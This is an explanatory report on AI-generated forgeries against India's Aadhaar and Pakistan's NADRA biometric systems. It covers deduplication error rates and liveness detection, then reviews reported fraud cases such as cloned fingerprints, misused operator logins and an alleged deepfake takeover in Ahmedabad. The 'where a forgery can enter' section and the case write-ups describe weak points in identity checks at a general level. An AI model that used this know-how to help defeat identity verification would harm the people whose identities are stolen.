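# AI-generated forgeries against national biometric identity and onboarding systems

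## How do national identity systems check who someone is?

A national biometric identity system is a government register that links each person's name, birth date and other details to a photograph of their face, their fingerprints and, in some countries, scans of their irises. Governments set up these registers partly because paper documents are slow to verify and easy to forge. Banks, phone companies, welfare offices and examination boards now rely on them too, often to check people their staff never meet. In each case, software compares a fresh sample, such as a selfie or a fingerprint scan, with one that an official or a company stored earlier. Generative AI, which can produce new images, video, sound and text, makes it easier to fake the fresh sample and sometimes the stored one. How much this helps a forger depends a great deal on which comparison they have to defeat.

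The largest register of this kind is India's Aadhaar. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) began the project in 2009 and gives each resident who enrols a 12-digit number. India's Ministry of Electronics & IT counted about 1.34 billion live holders in March 2026 and more than 170 billion authentications since the start (*Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system*, 2026). UIDAI's chairman, Neelkantha Mishra, said the system handles about 100 million authentications a day and that UIDAI was preparing for 250 to 300 million (Business Standard, *Aadhaar prepares to scale authentications to 300 million a day*, 2026). More than 600 organisations use the service. Some of the growth comes from mandatory use. Burt's *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory* (2026) describes a rule that requires biometric authentication for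 refills of subsidised cooking gas from 1 October 2026.

Pakistan founded its National Database and Registration Authority (NADRA) in 2000. According to its latest annual report, NADRA has registered 227 million citizens, nearly 97 per cent of the population (Zulfiqar, 2026, *NADRA achieves 97% national coverage as annual report highlights expanding registration network*). It holds the faces of 170 million people, nearly 1.64 billion fingerprints and the irises of only 7 million people. It carried out 465 million biometric verifications in 2025, or about 1.3 million a day. Dawn's *Over 31m births registered with UCs yet to be added* (2026), which covers the same report, gives 445 million verifications and 1.68 billion fingerprints. By either count, the daily volume is roughly an eightieth of that of India's Aadhaar system, although the Indian total also includes checks that use no biometric.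 These are the agencies' own counts.

### Enrolment and deduplication

Enrolment is the first registration of a person's biometrics and personal details. In India, according to the state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), an applicant goes to an enrolment agency, which works under a registrar, and hands over documents that support the claimed identity, birth date and address. The operator records ten fingerprints, two iris images and a photograph, as listed in Biometric Update's *Indian government conducts ongoing analysis of biometric identity database*. The operator's software encrypts these records and scans of the documents in a single packet and uploads it to UIDAI's central database. According to UIDAI's *Aadhaar Generation*, automated checks then look for damaged or invalid packets, after which staff check the photograph and data for gross errors, such as an image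 with no person in it or a face that clearly does not fit the stated age.

Pakistan has spread enrolment more widely. NADRA ran 938 registration centres and 231 mobile vans at the end of 2025, and has since added biometric tablets that let staff register people away from fixed centres, according to Macdonald (2026) in *Pakistan links academic records to digital ID, expands biometric enrollment*. Its phone app, Pak ID, captures fingerprints, a photograph and documents through the phone's camera and sensors, as Malik (2025) explains in *Digital ID for Development and Smart Governance*. Tariq Malik chaired NADRA twice and launched the app in late 2021. The app handled 15 per cent of NADRA's workload in 2025, and no official watches the capture for those applications.

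Biometrics prove least at enrolment, because the register has no earlier sample to compare with the applicant's face. The link between the person and the name therefore depends on the documents and the staff who accept them. To strengthen that link, UIDAI now uses software that extracts the details from a submitted document and compares them with the issuer's record, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *The Invisible Shield* (2026).

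At this stage, biometrics can show that the applicant has not registered before. This check, called deduplication, compares each new enrolment with every existing record. UIDAI first compares names and other details to find trivial duplicates, mostly people who applied again because their number was slow to arrive. It then sends the biometrics, with a reference number instead of a name, to three matching systems from different vendors, which search the whole register. A human reviewer examines every apparent duplicate before UIDAI turns anyone away. UIDAI takes no biometrics from children under five, so it compares only their details and runs the full search when they come back at five. UIDAI is also replacing older matching software with its own AI models for fingerprints, faces and irises, and says it is rerunning deduplication state by state.

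Matching software turns each sample into a template, a compact numerical description of its features, and scores how similar two templates are. A score above a set threshold counts as a match. The false match rate is how often the software matches samples from two different people. Raising the threshold lowers that rate, but the software then fails more often to match samples from the same person.

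In a search of a whole register the false match rate applies to every comparison, so its effect grows with the register:

expected false matches per enrolment = number of records × false match rate

India had issued about 1.42 billion Aadhaar numbers by August 2025, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025). At a false match rate of one in a billion, checking an honest new applicant against 1.4 billion records would produce an average of 1.4 false matches, each making the applicant look like a duplicate. The same matcher would produce an average of 0.17 false matches against NADRA's 170 million faces.

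The chance that a newcomer triggers at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of records and *f* is the false match rate. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, applied this formula to UIDAI's early results. For the figures above, it gives about 75 per cent in India and 16 per cent in Pakistan. A matcher that errs once in a billion comparisons is far more accurate than unlocking a phone requires, but it would still send about three in four honest Indian applicants to a human reviewer.

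Combining ten fingerprints and two irises keeps the number of false matches manageable. When the register held 84 million people, UIDAI estimated that 0.057 per cent of new applicants would trigger a false match. Deccan Herald's *Enrolment failure rate minimal* put this at about 570 manual reviews on a day with a million enrolments. That implies a false match rate of around seven in a trillion for each record searched. The Centre for Internet and Society noted that UIDAI's specification for the system should have produced a figure about six times lower. If the 2012 per-record rate had stayed the same while the register grew to 1.4 billion, nearly 10,000 in every million honest applicants would now need review. UIDAI has since changed its software, so this projection shows the effect of growth and does not measure today's system.

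The opposite error is enrolling the same person twice. UIDAI (2012) claimed that deduplication caught 99.965 per cent of duplicates. CAG later found that UIDAI had issued Aadhaar numbers to different residents with the same biometric data, and that UIDAI had cancelled more than 475,000 numbers as duplicates by November 2019. Searching the full register is therefore a strong check, but it is known to miss some duplicates even when no one uses generative AI to defeat it.

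### Authentication and onboarding

Authentication is a much narrower task. A person claims to be a particular record holder and supplies a fresh face, fingerprint or iris sample, which the software compares with that one record. If the false match rate is one in a million, a stranger who submits their own face under someone else's number has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, whether the register holds a thousand people or a billion. At a given false match rate, the expected number of false matches grows with the number of attempts by impostors.

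*Unlocking face authentication*, a guide by the consultancy MicroSave and UIDAI, describes two forms of Aadhaar authentication. In the simpler form, UIDAI returns only "yes" or "no". In the fuller form, called electronic know-your-customer or e-KYC, it returns the holder's photograph and personal details. Neither requires a biometric, because an organisation can instead send the holder's details for comparison or rely on a one-time code that UIDAI sends to the registered phone.

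NADRA has also had to build several ways to verify people, because fingerprints fade with age and manual work. For people whose fingerprints no longer scan, Malik describes a service that generates random questions from their records, such as the name of a child. Since January 2026 NADRA has also offered them certificates based on facial recognition, according to APP's *Facial recognition-biometric verification*. NADRA now promotes the Pak ID app for biometric verification as well, as Daily Pakistan's *NADRA reveals services available for biometric verification through Pak ID app* (2026) reported in November.

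A matcher alone cannot protect any of these checks, because a good matcher will also accept a photograph of the right face. Liveness detection addresses this by checking that the sample comes from a living person who is present. Technical standards call the part that catches false samples presentation attack detection (PAD). Testers measure it with two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks wrongly accepted as genuine, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine people wrongly rejected as attacks. Making the check stricter usually lowers the APCER and raises the BPCER. At this scale, even a BPCER of 1 per cent would reject a million of every 100 million genuine attempts.

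UIDAI states that it uses liveness detection widely. One of its officials said that every fingerprint submitted for authentication is checked this way, as Business Today reported in *AI has industrialised deception* (2026). For faces, MicroSave describes unpredictable prompts to blink or smile. None of these statements includes an error rate for the checks. MicroSave reports 84 per cent "accuracy" for face authentication and 81 per cent for fingerprints and irises. However, a footnote defines accuracy as the share of all transactions that succeed, including repeat attempts by the same person, so successful fraud would raise the figure.

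Onboarding is the identity check that a bank, phone company or other service makes when someone opens an account. It builds on the earlier steps. Almost all Indian phone companies have adopted Aadhaar face authentication for new customers, and several banks have tested a fully remote version in which a video call follows the face check. Pakistanis have opened 10.6 million accounts through the Asaan scheme, which relies on SIM cards that phone companies had already linked to a NADRA biometric check. The bank therefore depends on how well the phone company checked the customer's identity.

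Other onboarding systems don't consult a register. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and the company's software compares the two. The software can also inspect the document for signs of tampering, but it doesn't check whether the issuing government has any record of that person. Signed credentials fall between these two designs. They contain identity data with a digital signature showing who issued the data and that nobody has altered it. Aadhaar holders can share their details in this form, as a QR code or a file, and the recipient can check the signature without contacting UIDAI.

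### What generative models produce

Forgers can use four kinds of AI output. Image models produce photographs of faces, either of people who have never existed or of real people in poses or settings that no camera recorded. Video models make a face move, speak and turn, and related software can replace the face of someone moving in front of a camera with another person's. A deepfake is an image, video or voice that AI has made or altered to resemble a real person. Models trained on fingerprints produce images of natural-looking ridge patterns that belong to nobody. Image models can also render identity cards, utility bills and certificates with any name and photograph the user chooses.

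Copying a real biometric is older and simpler than generating one. The forger reproduces something taken from a particular person, such as a fingerprint left on a form or a record stolen from a database. In September 2026 Pakistan's cybercrime investigators said that a single raid had recovered fingerprints and other biometric data of 600,000 citizens, according to Dunya News' *NCCIA recovers biometric data of 600,000 citizens during raid* (2026). Collecting that data did not require a generative model. A model cannot work out the ridges of a stranger's finger without some image of them, because the pattern cannot be inferred from the person's name or face. Generative models can extend a copy, for example by turning one still photograph into a moving face that responds to a prompt, which affects liveness detection more than matching. They can also create any number of people who do not exist.

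### Where a forgery can enter

**Supporting documents** matter most at enrolment, when no earlier biometric exists, and in onboarding that never consults a register. UIDAI compares documents with the issuer's record, which makes forged images much less useful, because even a perfect-looking certificate fails if the issuer has no such entry. This works only where issuers keep records that UIDAI can query.

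In a presentation attack, a forger shows a false biometric, such as a screen, mask or artificial finger, to a genuine camera or scanner. Authentication systems have faced this type of attack the longest. MicroSave cited fraud with cloned fingerprints as one reason for adding face authentication to payments. When an operator or shop assistant holds the device, the forger also has to deceive that person, but nobody is watching when a customer authenticates alone at home.

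**The path from sensor to server.** In an injection attack, the forger feeds false images or video into the system in place of what its camera sees. Encryption doesn't prevent this if the false image arrives before the software encrypts the data. The type of device therefore matters. UIDAI's rules allow only certified devices, and fingerprint scanners are dedicated hardware. Face authentication, by contrast, works on "any entry level smartphone", according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Use of Aadhaar-Based Face Authentication in National Examinations* (2025). The phone needs no registration, but it must meet certain specifications and run UIDAI's capture app, and an auditor must examine the app that the bank or agency builds around it. UIDAI has since released a kit that lets partner banks and businesses run face authentication locally, as Business Today reported in *UIDAI launches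 new face authentication software development kit to ease Aadhaar access* (2026). This probably increases the number of places where someone has to protect the capture software from tampering.

**The operator's credentials.** Enrolment staff can enter data into the register that the public cannot, so attackers have reason to steal or rent their logins. UIDAI requires operators to sign off every update request with their own biometric, so their fingerprints are a target too. A corrupt operator can enter false data without forging anything. Malik writes that NADRA, which has 23,000 employees, opened over 500 inquiries and dismissed more than 325 people during his second term, but he does not say how many of these cases concerned false records.

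**Changing a record.** Registers need updating when people move house, marry or change phones. UIDAI's *Updating Data on Aadhaar* explains that holders can change an address online with a one-time code and an uploaded document, which staff verify afterwards. The phone number matters more, because UIDAI sends the codes there. Holders used to have to visit an enrolment centre to change it, but the app that UIDAI launched in January 2026 lets them do it themselves, according to the Government of Goa's *New Aadhaar App* (2026). Mathrubhumi's *UIDAI is enabling residents to update their Aadhaar-linked mobile numbers from home* explains that the change requires a code and face authentication. If the system wrongly accepts a face at this step, it could affect every later check that relies on a code. UIDAI also offers a "biometric lock", which lets holders block all biometric authentication on their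 number. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Over 2.5 Crore Aadhaar Numbers of Deceased Persons Deactivated* (2026) lists the lock among the measures against identity fraud.

### Impersonating a real person and inventing a new one

Authentication compares a submitted photograph with the one stored under the claimed identity number. A photograph of an invented person will therefore fail, however realistic it is, just as the forger's own selfie would, apart from the accidental matches that the false match rate allows. Even with generative AI, a forger must impersonate a real person, which takes that person's number, a likeness good enough for the matcher, and a way past liveness detection. Generative AI can help with the likeness and with the movement needed to pass liveness detection.

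At enrolment, deduplication searches for a previous record and lets an applicant through if it finds none. Neither an honest newcomer nor an invented person has a previous record, so deduplication cannot tell them apart and was never meant to. It can stop the same biometrics from being enrolled again under a second name. This gives the full Aadhaar procedure more protection than a photograph alone would, because an adult must also provide ten fingerprints and two iris scans, normally in person in front of an operator. A fraudster can use their own fingers and eyes to enrol an invented person only if they have not already enrolled, and deduplication should catch a second attempt. To enrol many invented people, someone would have to forge the other biometrics as well or have the operator's help. NADRA's records rely more on faces and fingerprints because so few include an iris scan. According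 to Khan (2026), in *NADRA expands iris scan facility*, NADRA has begun to extend iris scans to children at more than 5,000 counters to combat identity theft.

Invented people are most useful to forgers when onboarding compares a selfie only with a document. The forger puts the invented face on the document and presents the same face to the camera. The matcher correctly gives a high score because both pictures show the same face, and there is no real customer who might notice the account and complain. A forger can also print an invented face beside a real person's name and number. That person is then a victim, but the company never sees their photograph.

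A company can block made-up identities by querying the register or by checking the signature on a credential. Under e-KYC, UIDAI supplies the photograph and details, and under offline verification, the signature shows that UIDAI issued them. A forger therefore needs a real person's identity. Either check must also compare the applicant with the photograph on record, because a credential used by someone else still has a valid signature, and a one-time code shows only that somebody has the phone.

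## What forgeries have been documented against Aadhaar?

The best-documented forgeries against Aadhaar are copies of real people's fingerprints, which thieves have used to withdraw money from bank accounts. Police have also described false enrolments made with operators' logins and, in Ahmedabad in 2026, the use of AI-made face videos to take over a businessman's record. Most of this evidence comes from police announcements at the time of an arrest, before any court has tested it, and is a poor guide to how often such fraud succeeds.

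### Copied fingerprints in the payment system

The Aadhaar-enabled Payment System (AePS) lets people withdraw cash with an Aadhaar number and a fingerprint, without a card or PIN. An agent, often a shopkeeper, holds the terminal. Indians withdraw around 10 billion rupees a day this way, according to Biometric Update's *India continues its fight against Aadhaar fraud*. The system is useful where bank branches are scarce, but a good copy of one fingerprint may be enough to withdraw money from someone's account.

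In the southern state of Karnataka, fraudsters downloaded thumbprints and Aadhaar numbers from the government department that registers property sales, then made artificial prints that the payment system accepted, according to Biometric Update's *Missing fingerprint liveness detection opens the door for Aadhaar spoofing attacks*. They withdrew money without the account holders' knowledge. Police in Bengaluru, the state capital, arrested seven people over more than 120 such crimes. They allege that members of the network sold each stolen set of data for at least 5,000 rupees (about US$60 at the time) to others who made the artificial prints. A senior officer said that new cases fell significantly after the state improved security on its property portal, but he gave no figures.

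Generative AI has no evident role in the Karnataka cases. Leaked property records supplied both the victim's fingerprint and the matching Aadhaar number, so the forgers had no need for a generative model. The fraud depended mainly on that leak, and a gap in liveness detection let the copied fingerprints through.

UIDAI had announced a fix for that gap in February 2023. The software, built in-house using machine learning, checks both the minutiae of a fingerprint (the points where ridges end or fork) and the full image, according to ThePrint's *UIDAI rolls out new security mechanism for robust fingerprint-based Aadhaar authentication*. A good copy has the same minutiae as the real finger, but the full image may show traces of an artificial surface. However, The Hindu traced the Karnataka withdrawals to transactions that did not use liveness detection, and UIDAI did not answer its questions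 about why. UIDAI also declined to give MediaNama, an Indian technology news site, details of the liveness project such as the tender, according to Biometric Update's *UIDAI refuses disclosure on liveness project*.

National figures give only a rough idea of the scale. In July 2024 the government told parliament that citizens had reported around 29,000 AePS frauds to the national cybercrime portal, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Biometric Cloning for Financial Fraud* (2024). It could not say how many involved cloned biometrics, because the National Crime Records Bureau keeps no separate count. Biometric Update reported that the ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre attributed 11 per cent of online financial scams in 2023 to AePS. Neither figure measures forged fingerprints, since both can include cases where an agent tricked a customer into approving a larger withdrawal,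 and both miss victims who never check their balance.

Several official countermeasures limit losses without detecting a false finger. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs AePS, capped cash withdrawals and merchant payments at a combined 50,000 rupees a month. It also advised banks to switch the service off for certain types of account and to let other customers switch it off themselves. Agents must now authenticate with their own biometrics for each transaction, which should make it easier to identify an agent whose terminal keeps appearing in complaints. Karnataka planned to hide the first eight digits of Aadhaar numbers on registration documents, but police pointed out that people had ignored a similar existing rule.

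Fraudsters can also collect biometrics directly from their owners. In October 2026 Delhi Police arrested two men accused of running fake health camps to gather villagers' Aadhaar and biometric details. Police say the men used these details to activate more than 3,000 e-SIMs (phone subscriptions that need no physical card) linked to frauds worth 26.4 million rupees, according to Rediff's *Fake Health Camps Used For Aadhaar-eSIM Cyber Fraud* (2026). If the men ran a phone company's identity check with a villager in front of them, liveness detection would have correctly passed the villager, who was alive and present but misled about the purpose.

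### False records made with operators' credentials

An enrolment operator's login can be used to create or change many records, while a stolen fingerprint gives access to one person's account. In April 2026 police in the northern state of Rajasthan arrested a man who they say ran an unauthorised Aadhaar centre with other operators' credentials. The head of the state's Anti-Terrorism Squad said the centre used dummy fingerprints and copied eye images to get past biometric authentication, and also used false signatures on enrolment receipts. Police seized an iris scanner and fingerprint devices but had not yet established how many false cards the man had issued, according to Rediff's *Aadhaar Racket Busted In Rajasthan, One Arrested* (2026).

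Police did not make clear whose fingerprints the dummies copied. Copies of the operators' fingerprints would let someone else sign off work under their names. If the dummies stood in for applicants, they would have put false biometrics into the register, and deduplication would catch those only if the same prints were already on file.

Police in neighbouring Uttar Pradesh made similar allegations in August 2025, when the state's Anti-Terrorism Squad arrested a group it accused of using authorised operators' credentials and copied biometrics to issue Aadhaar cards based on forged documents. In both states, the alleged fraud depended mainly on using someone else's access. An AI-generated face or fingerprint would have been of little use to either group without a working operator login.

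Forged documents can be enough to make smaller changes to an Aadhaar record. The Ministry of Electronics & IT says one of Aadhaar's safeguards is that holders can change personal details only with approved types of document. *Mumbai Police Bust Alleged Aadhaar Address Update Racket In Govandi* (Kharade) reports that police made undercover visits to two businesses, then registered a case against four people over address updates that allegedly relied on forged documents. An image model could produce documents like these, but so could ordinary editing software.

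### The Ahmedabad case

In late April 2026, police in Ahmedabad, Gujarat, announced the arrest of four people over the takeover of a local businessman's Aadhaar record. He had complained that someone had changed the mobile number linked to his Aadhaar and had opened bank accounts and applied for loans in his name, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Ahmedabad cyber police bust deepfake-enabled Aadhaar fraud racket, four arrested* (2026).

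Police allege that the group used AI to turn a photograph of the businessman into a video in which his face appeared to move naturally, then showed it to equipment that Common Service Centres use to update Aadhaar records. These centres are local outlets, often privately run, where people can use government services. If the allegation is true, this was a presentation attack. Police say the equipment accepted the video as a living person and the group replaced the businessman's phone number with one they controlled. He never received a one-time code to warn him, according to NDTV.

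The phone number was more useful than any single account because whoever held it received the codes for both banking services and DigiLocker, the government's online store of personal documents. Deputy Commissioner Lavina Sinha said that the group opened an account and borrowed 25,000 rupees, according to Lokmat Times' *Ahmedabad Cyber Police arrest four accused of Aadhaar-based fraud of Rs 25,000* (2026). Investigators believe there were other victims. They described typical loans of 25,000 to 50,000 rupees and annual takings of 1 million to 1.5 million rupees, according to Lokmat Times' *Social media photos to fake loans* (2026). If all of that income came from loans, the group would have taken out between 20 and 60 a year, which is a small operation and far from mass exploitation of Aadhaar.

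Three of the first four people arrested had links to service centres. Police accuse one of supplying update kits for a commission and another of passing on the kit used in the businessman's case, which they say they have recovered. They had previously booked the second man in a separate case about fake Aadhaar cards. On 8 May police announced three more arrests, bringing the total to seven, and said they were still looking for an eighth suspect. They allege that one of the three supplied victims' data, one handled the AI tools and opened accounts, and one let loan money pass through his bank accounts. Gujarat Samachar's *Cyber Cell busts AI-driven deepfake loan fraud racket, three more masterminds arrested* (2026) and NDTV reported parts of this account. The allegations against the suspects include conspiracy, forgery and identity theft. Police said they had told the Aadhaar authorities about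 "serious loopholes" in identity verification.

No charge sheet, court finding or UIDAI reply to these allegations appears to be public. The evidence for the changed phone number and the loan applications comes partly from the businessman's own complaint, and UIDAI and the lenders should hold records that could confirm them. Police statements are the only source for the claims about AI, including that the video existed, how the group made it and whether it fooled the equipment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1472* (2026) adds no independent support, because its only source is the Gujarat Samachar article about the first arrests.

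Accounts also differ on how the businessman discovered the fraud. Sinha told reporters that he became suspicious when his one-time codes stopped arriving. Gujarat Samachar, citing the formal complaint, wrote that he found the changed number while trying to use Aadhaar-linked services for business paperwork. According to DeshGujarat's *AI Deepfake Aadhaar Scam Exposed in Ahmedabad; Four Accused Nabbed* (2026), the fraud came to light only through unusual loan enquiries in his credit report. These accounts may describe different stages of a gradual discovery.

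The disagreement about the video matters more. According to most reports, the group used it to change the phone number. But in remarks quoted by Lokmat Times, Sinha mentioned the video after the change of number and just before the new bank account. If events happened in that order, the face check that failed may have been part of opening the account, and the number may have been changed some other way. Police have also given different sources for the photograph. Some accounts mention social media, while one officer spoke of Aadhaar photographs. A picture from the victim's own Aadhaar record would be unusually easy to match, since it would be the same as the image the system holds, or close to it.

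If the main police account is right, the group used an AI-generated video to imitate the live face of the absent man whose record they wanted to change. The service centres provided the equipment and the operator's approval, and leaked data provided the Aadhaar number. A copied fingerprint served the same purpose in the Karnataka withdrawals, but it required a leaked print, and photographs of faces are much easier to find. The video could work only because nobody at the counter objected, since an honest operator would have noticed that the customer was a picture on a screen. The alleged insiders were therefore at least as important as the AI, although insiders could matter less where people authenticate alone on their own phones.

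### UIDAI's security claim and the Home Ministry's warning

About a year before the arrests, the Ministry of Electronics & IT's press release *UIDAI's AI-Powered Aadhaar Face Authentication sees over 130.5 Crore transactions* (2025) described Aadhaar face authentication as "safe against any video replay attacks and static photo authentication attempts". A video replay attack plays a recording to the camera. An AI-made video on a screen reaches the camera in the same way, so police in Ahmedabad are alleging the type of attack that the ministry had ruled out.

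Even if true, the allegation does not quite refute the claim, because the press release was about software that runs on Android and iOS phones, whereas police describe an update kit at a service centre. UIDAI does not appear to have said whether the two use the same liveness detection. But because the claim uses the word "any", a single confirmed success against the same software would disprove it. The release included no test results, and UIDAI has not published any since. It did report 1.3 billion face authentications since October 2022, but heavy use is weak evidence of security, because a successful forgery looks like an ordinary transaction until somebody complains.

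On 10 June 2026, six weeks after the first Ahmedabad arrests, I4C issued a national advisory warning that criminals could use AI-made video to get past facial authentication, liveness detection and the video calls that some banks use for onboarding (The New Indian Express, *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs*, 2026). Officials were particularly concerned that criminals may take pictures people have posted online, or use fake job interviews and other deceptive video calls to record a victim's face in motion. I4C advised banks and financial technology companies to add deepfake detection to onboarding. It urged the public to watch for unexpected login alerts and to contact their phone company if their service suddenly stops.

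The advisory is evidence that officials take the threat seriously, but it gives no case numbers to show how common the fraud is. IANS's *AI deepfakes emerging as new threat to financial systems, warns Centre* (2026) reported that I4C said it had drawn on observed trends and that its references to identity systems did not imply a weakness in any particular one. The advisory therefore neither confirms nor contradicts what police say happened in Ahmedabad.

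I4C called locking one's biometrics the strongest defence against this kind of remote identity theft, and Ahmedabad police gave similar advice, as NDTV reported. While the lock is on, even a perfect forgery should fail. But the lock only protects people who know about it and turn it on before anyone targets them. It is also inconvenient for anyone who authenticates regularly, such as households that now need a biometric check to refill subsidised cooking gas.

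### What UIDAI has done since 2023

In October 2025, UIDAI asked outside developers for ways to detect deepfakes, masks and other false faces during authentication, in real time or close to it. It wanted methods that would work across different groups of people, devices and surroundings. Applications closed on 15 November, according to *UIDAI Seeks Real-Time or Near Real-Time Attack Detection Solutions to Defeat Deepfakes*, a notice from Digital India, the government's digital services programme. The call suggests that UIDAI regarded the problem as less settled than it appeared in the press release six months earlier. It is not an admission that anyone had broken the system, since agencies often look for better defences before the existing ones fail.

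In February 2026, UIDAI announced a deduplication platform that includes new matching software it developed with the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad. UIDAI expected the platform to cover the whole country within months, according to LatestLY's *UIDAI Launches AI-Powered Invisible Shield to Secure Aadhaar Data*. Digital India noted that the platform applies to updates as well as enrolments. UIDAI presented the platform, along with automated document checks, as protection against identity fraud, according to Biometric Update's *UIDAI rolls out home-grown biometric deduplication platform, ID document verification*.

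Better deduplication should make it harder to enrol the same fingers under a second name, and the document checks should expose some forged proofs of address. It is not clear that either would have prevented the fraud alleged in Ahmedabad. The face in that case matched the record because it was the victim's own, so a search for duplicates would have found nothing wrong.

UIDAI also tries to spot suspicious authentication attempts as they happen. At a summit in February 2026, its head of engineering, Barada Prasad Sabut, said it had seen "a good amount of success" with liveness detection for both fingers and faces, but gave no error rates, according to The Sociable. When an attempt looks suspicious, UIDAI can use an automated voice system in local languages to ask the resident whether it was genuine, Business Today reported. This could work well against a copied fingerprint, because the real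 owner would answer. It would be much less effective after a fraudster has replaced the resident's phone number, unless UIDAI also contacts the old one.

This makes the security of phone-number changes more important. According to UIDAI's *Press Releases*, a million people had updated their numbers through its new app by 19 February 2026, a month after the app's release. The app checks the user's face with no operator in the room to help a forger, as an insider allegedly did in Ahmedabad, or to notice that the camera is being shown a screen. The following month UIDAI started a bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers to report security flaws.

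UIDAI released a software kit in September 2026 so that customers of a bank or other service no longer need a separate UIDAI app for face authentication. By then, face authentication had handled more than 5 billion transactions, almost four times the total in the April 2025 press release, and nearly 200 organisations had adopted it, according to Prokerala's *UIDAI launches Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK and Sandbox* (2026). At the launch, UIDAI's chairman called the contest with fraudsters a "cat-and-mouse game" and said that UIDAI was getting smarter too, according to Rediff's *How UIDAI Is Using AI To Outsmart Aadhaar Fraudsters* (2026). He said Aadhaar had liveness tests for faces and thumbprints well before AI became a buzzword.

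The kit includes UIDAI's liveness detection and comes with a test environment where developers can simulate failures, including spoofing attempts, before they offer the service to customers. A bank can use this to check that its app responds correctly when the software flags a false face, but it needs figures from UIDAI to know how often the software misses one.

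## What has happened in Pakistan and other countries?

In Pakistan too, the documented forgeries are copies of real people's fingerprints, although fraudsters there have mostly used them to get SIM cards in other people's names. The authorities responded by introducing liveness detection and then, in 2026, by moving towards face recognition. Generative AI can imitate faces more easily than fingerprints, and police in mainland China and Hong Kong have already described gangs using AI-made faces to try to pass identity checks. Only the Hong Kong police said how often this worked.

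### How SIM cards came to depend on NADRA

Anyone who buys or replaces a SIM card in Pakistan has to give their national identity number and place a finger on the seller's device to be authenticated against NADRA's register. The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), which regulates phone companies, introduced this check in 2014. The system also gives each sale a unique number so that investigators can trace the person responsible for misuse, according to PTA's *Telecom Industry Starts Issuing SIMs through Multi Finger Biometric Verification System* (2022). PTA then extended the check to about 100 million SIMs that companies had sold without it. Its chairman said companies had verified 53 million of these in 38 days, according to Biometric Update's *Pakistan government verifies 53 million SIMs via biometric system*.

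A fraudster who obtains a SIM can receive the one-time codes that banks send to it, and the Asaan accounts described earlier rely on the phone company's identity check. Shopkeepers hold the fingerprint devices used for that check, often far from any official, and by 2022 Pakistan had more than 300,000 such devices.

### The Faisalabad seizure and the new devices

In November 2021 the Federal Investigation Agency (FIA) arrested two men in Faisalabad, whom it accused of activating SIMs with fake fingerprints and using the SIMs for fraudulent calls. It recovered more than 6,000 artificial thumbprints, 7,000 SIMs and 19 verification devices, according to ProPakistani's *FIA Arrests Fraudsters Involved in Activating SIMs Through Fake Fingerprints* (2021). An FIA officer told Dawn that raids in two other districts turned up another 8,600 artificial prints and 11,000 SIMs, and that one group of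 suspects owned a phone company franchise. Both sets of seizures included between one and two SIMs per artificial print, which suggests that the forgers made a separate copy for each victim and used it only once or twice.

Most of the false prints in circulation came from people who had died, according to Biometric Update's *Pakistan turns to fingerprint liveness detection to shut down fraudulent SIM business*. Others came from official documents such as voter cards, sometimes with help from insiders. If NADRA had promptly recorded the deaths and blocked the numbers, copies of dead people's prints would have been useless, however good they were.

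An FIA cybercrime official told a parliamentary committee that month that NADRA's data had been hacked. He later said he meant that the biometric system was compromised during SIM verification, according to Dawn's *Nadra's biometric data has been compromised, FIA official tells NA body* (2021). NADRA and the FIA then denied the whole report, according to Biometric Update's *Arrests in Pakistan for fake fingerprint biometrics, NADRA breach alleged*. The seizures are evidence of artificial prints and do not show that anyone broke into the central register. A breach of the register could expose almost every adult in Pakistan, whereas artificial prints threaten only the people whose fingerprints a forger already has.

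PTA's chairman told the same committee that he had ordered phone companies to install devices that check for a live finger. PTA had also cut off 2,962 retailers, barred 360,569 identity numbers from new SIMs and fined two companies a total of 150 million Pakistani rupees, according to ProPakistani. In late 2022 the companies began checking two fingers, which the system chooses at random, instead of one chosen by the seller. PTA said this would make the use of fake fingerprints "impossible".

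The gain depends on how many of the victim's fingers the forger has copied. If the system picks two of ten fingers at random, a forger with copies of *k* fingers will have the right pair with probability *k*(*k* − 1)/90. That probability is zero with one copied finger, 1 in 45 with two, 2 in 9 with five, and 1 with all ten. The change therefore protects well against forgeries made from the single thumbprint that people leave on paper forms, but it does nothing against a leak of all ten prints.

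Early evidence that the new system worked was weak. Pakistan's mobile subscriptions fell by 630,000 in October 2022, to 193.5 million, and Biometric Update's *NADRA details Pakistan’s stronger fingerprint biometric system for SIM registration* repeated the explanation that the updated verification had reduced illegal sales. But the same article dates the new system to November, so it cannot have caused the October fall. The earlier live-finger devices might have contributed.

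### Fraud after the upgrade

By 2026 investigators were finding stolen fingerprints stored as computer files, in much larger numbers than the artificial thumbs found in 2021. In March, PTA and the National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA) raided a phone company franchise in Punjab and found 224,201 digital fingerprints on one phone, according to APP's *PTA intensifies crackdown on illegal SIM issuance*. If the files held all ten fingers of each victim, they came from about 22,000 people. If they held one finger each, they came from about 224,000 people, but the two-finger check should have blocked most attempts to use them.

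In June, PTA fined Zong, one of the main operators, 116.7 million rupees (about US$430,000) after a customer complained that someone had activated two SIMs on their identity number. According to CW Pakistan's *PTA Fines Zong Rs 116.7 Million Over Illegal SIM Activations* (2026), the regulator found that Zong had not verified that subscribers were physically present and had not enforced live-finger detection on its devices. It also found that one device had activated a disproportionate number of SIMs for women from several districts. Zong replied that every activation had gone through approved biometric procedures and that its reviews had found no manipulation. Both accounts could be true, since a device that does not check for a live finger will record a good copy of a fingerprint as an ordinary match. The same weakness appeared in the Karnataka withdrawals in India.

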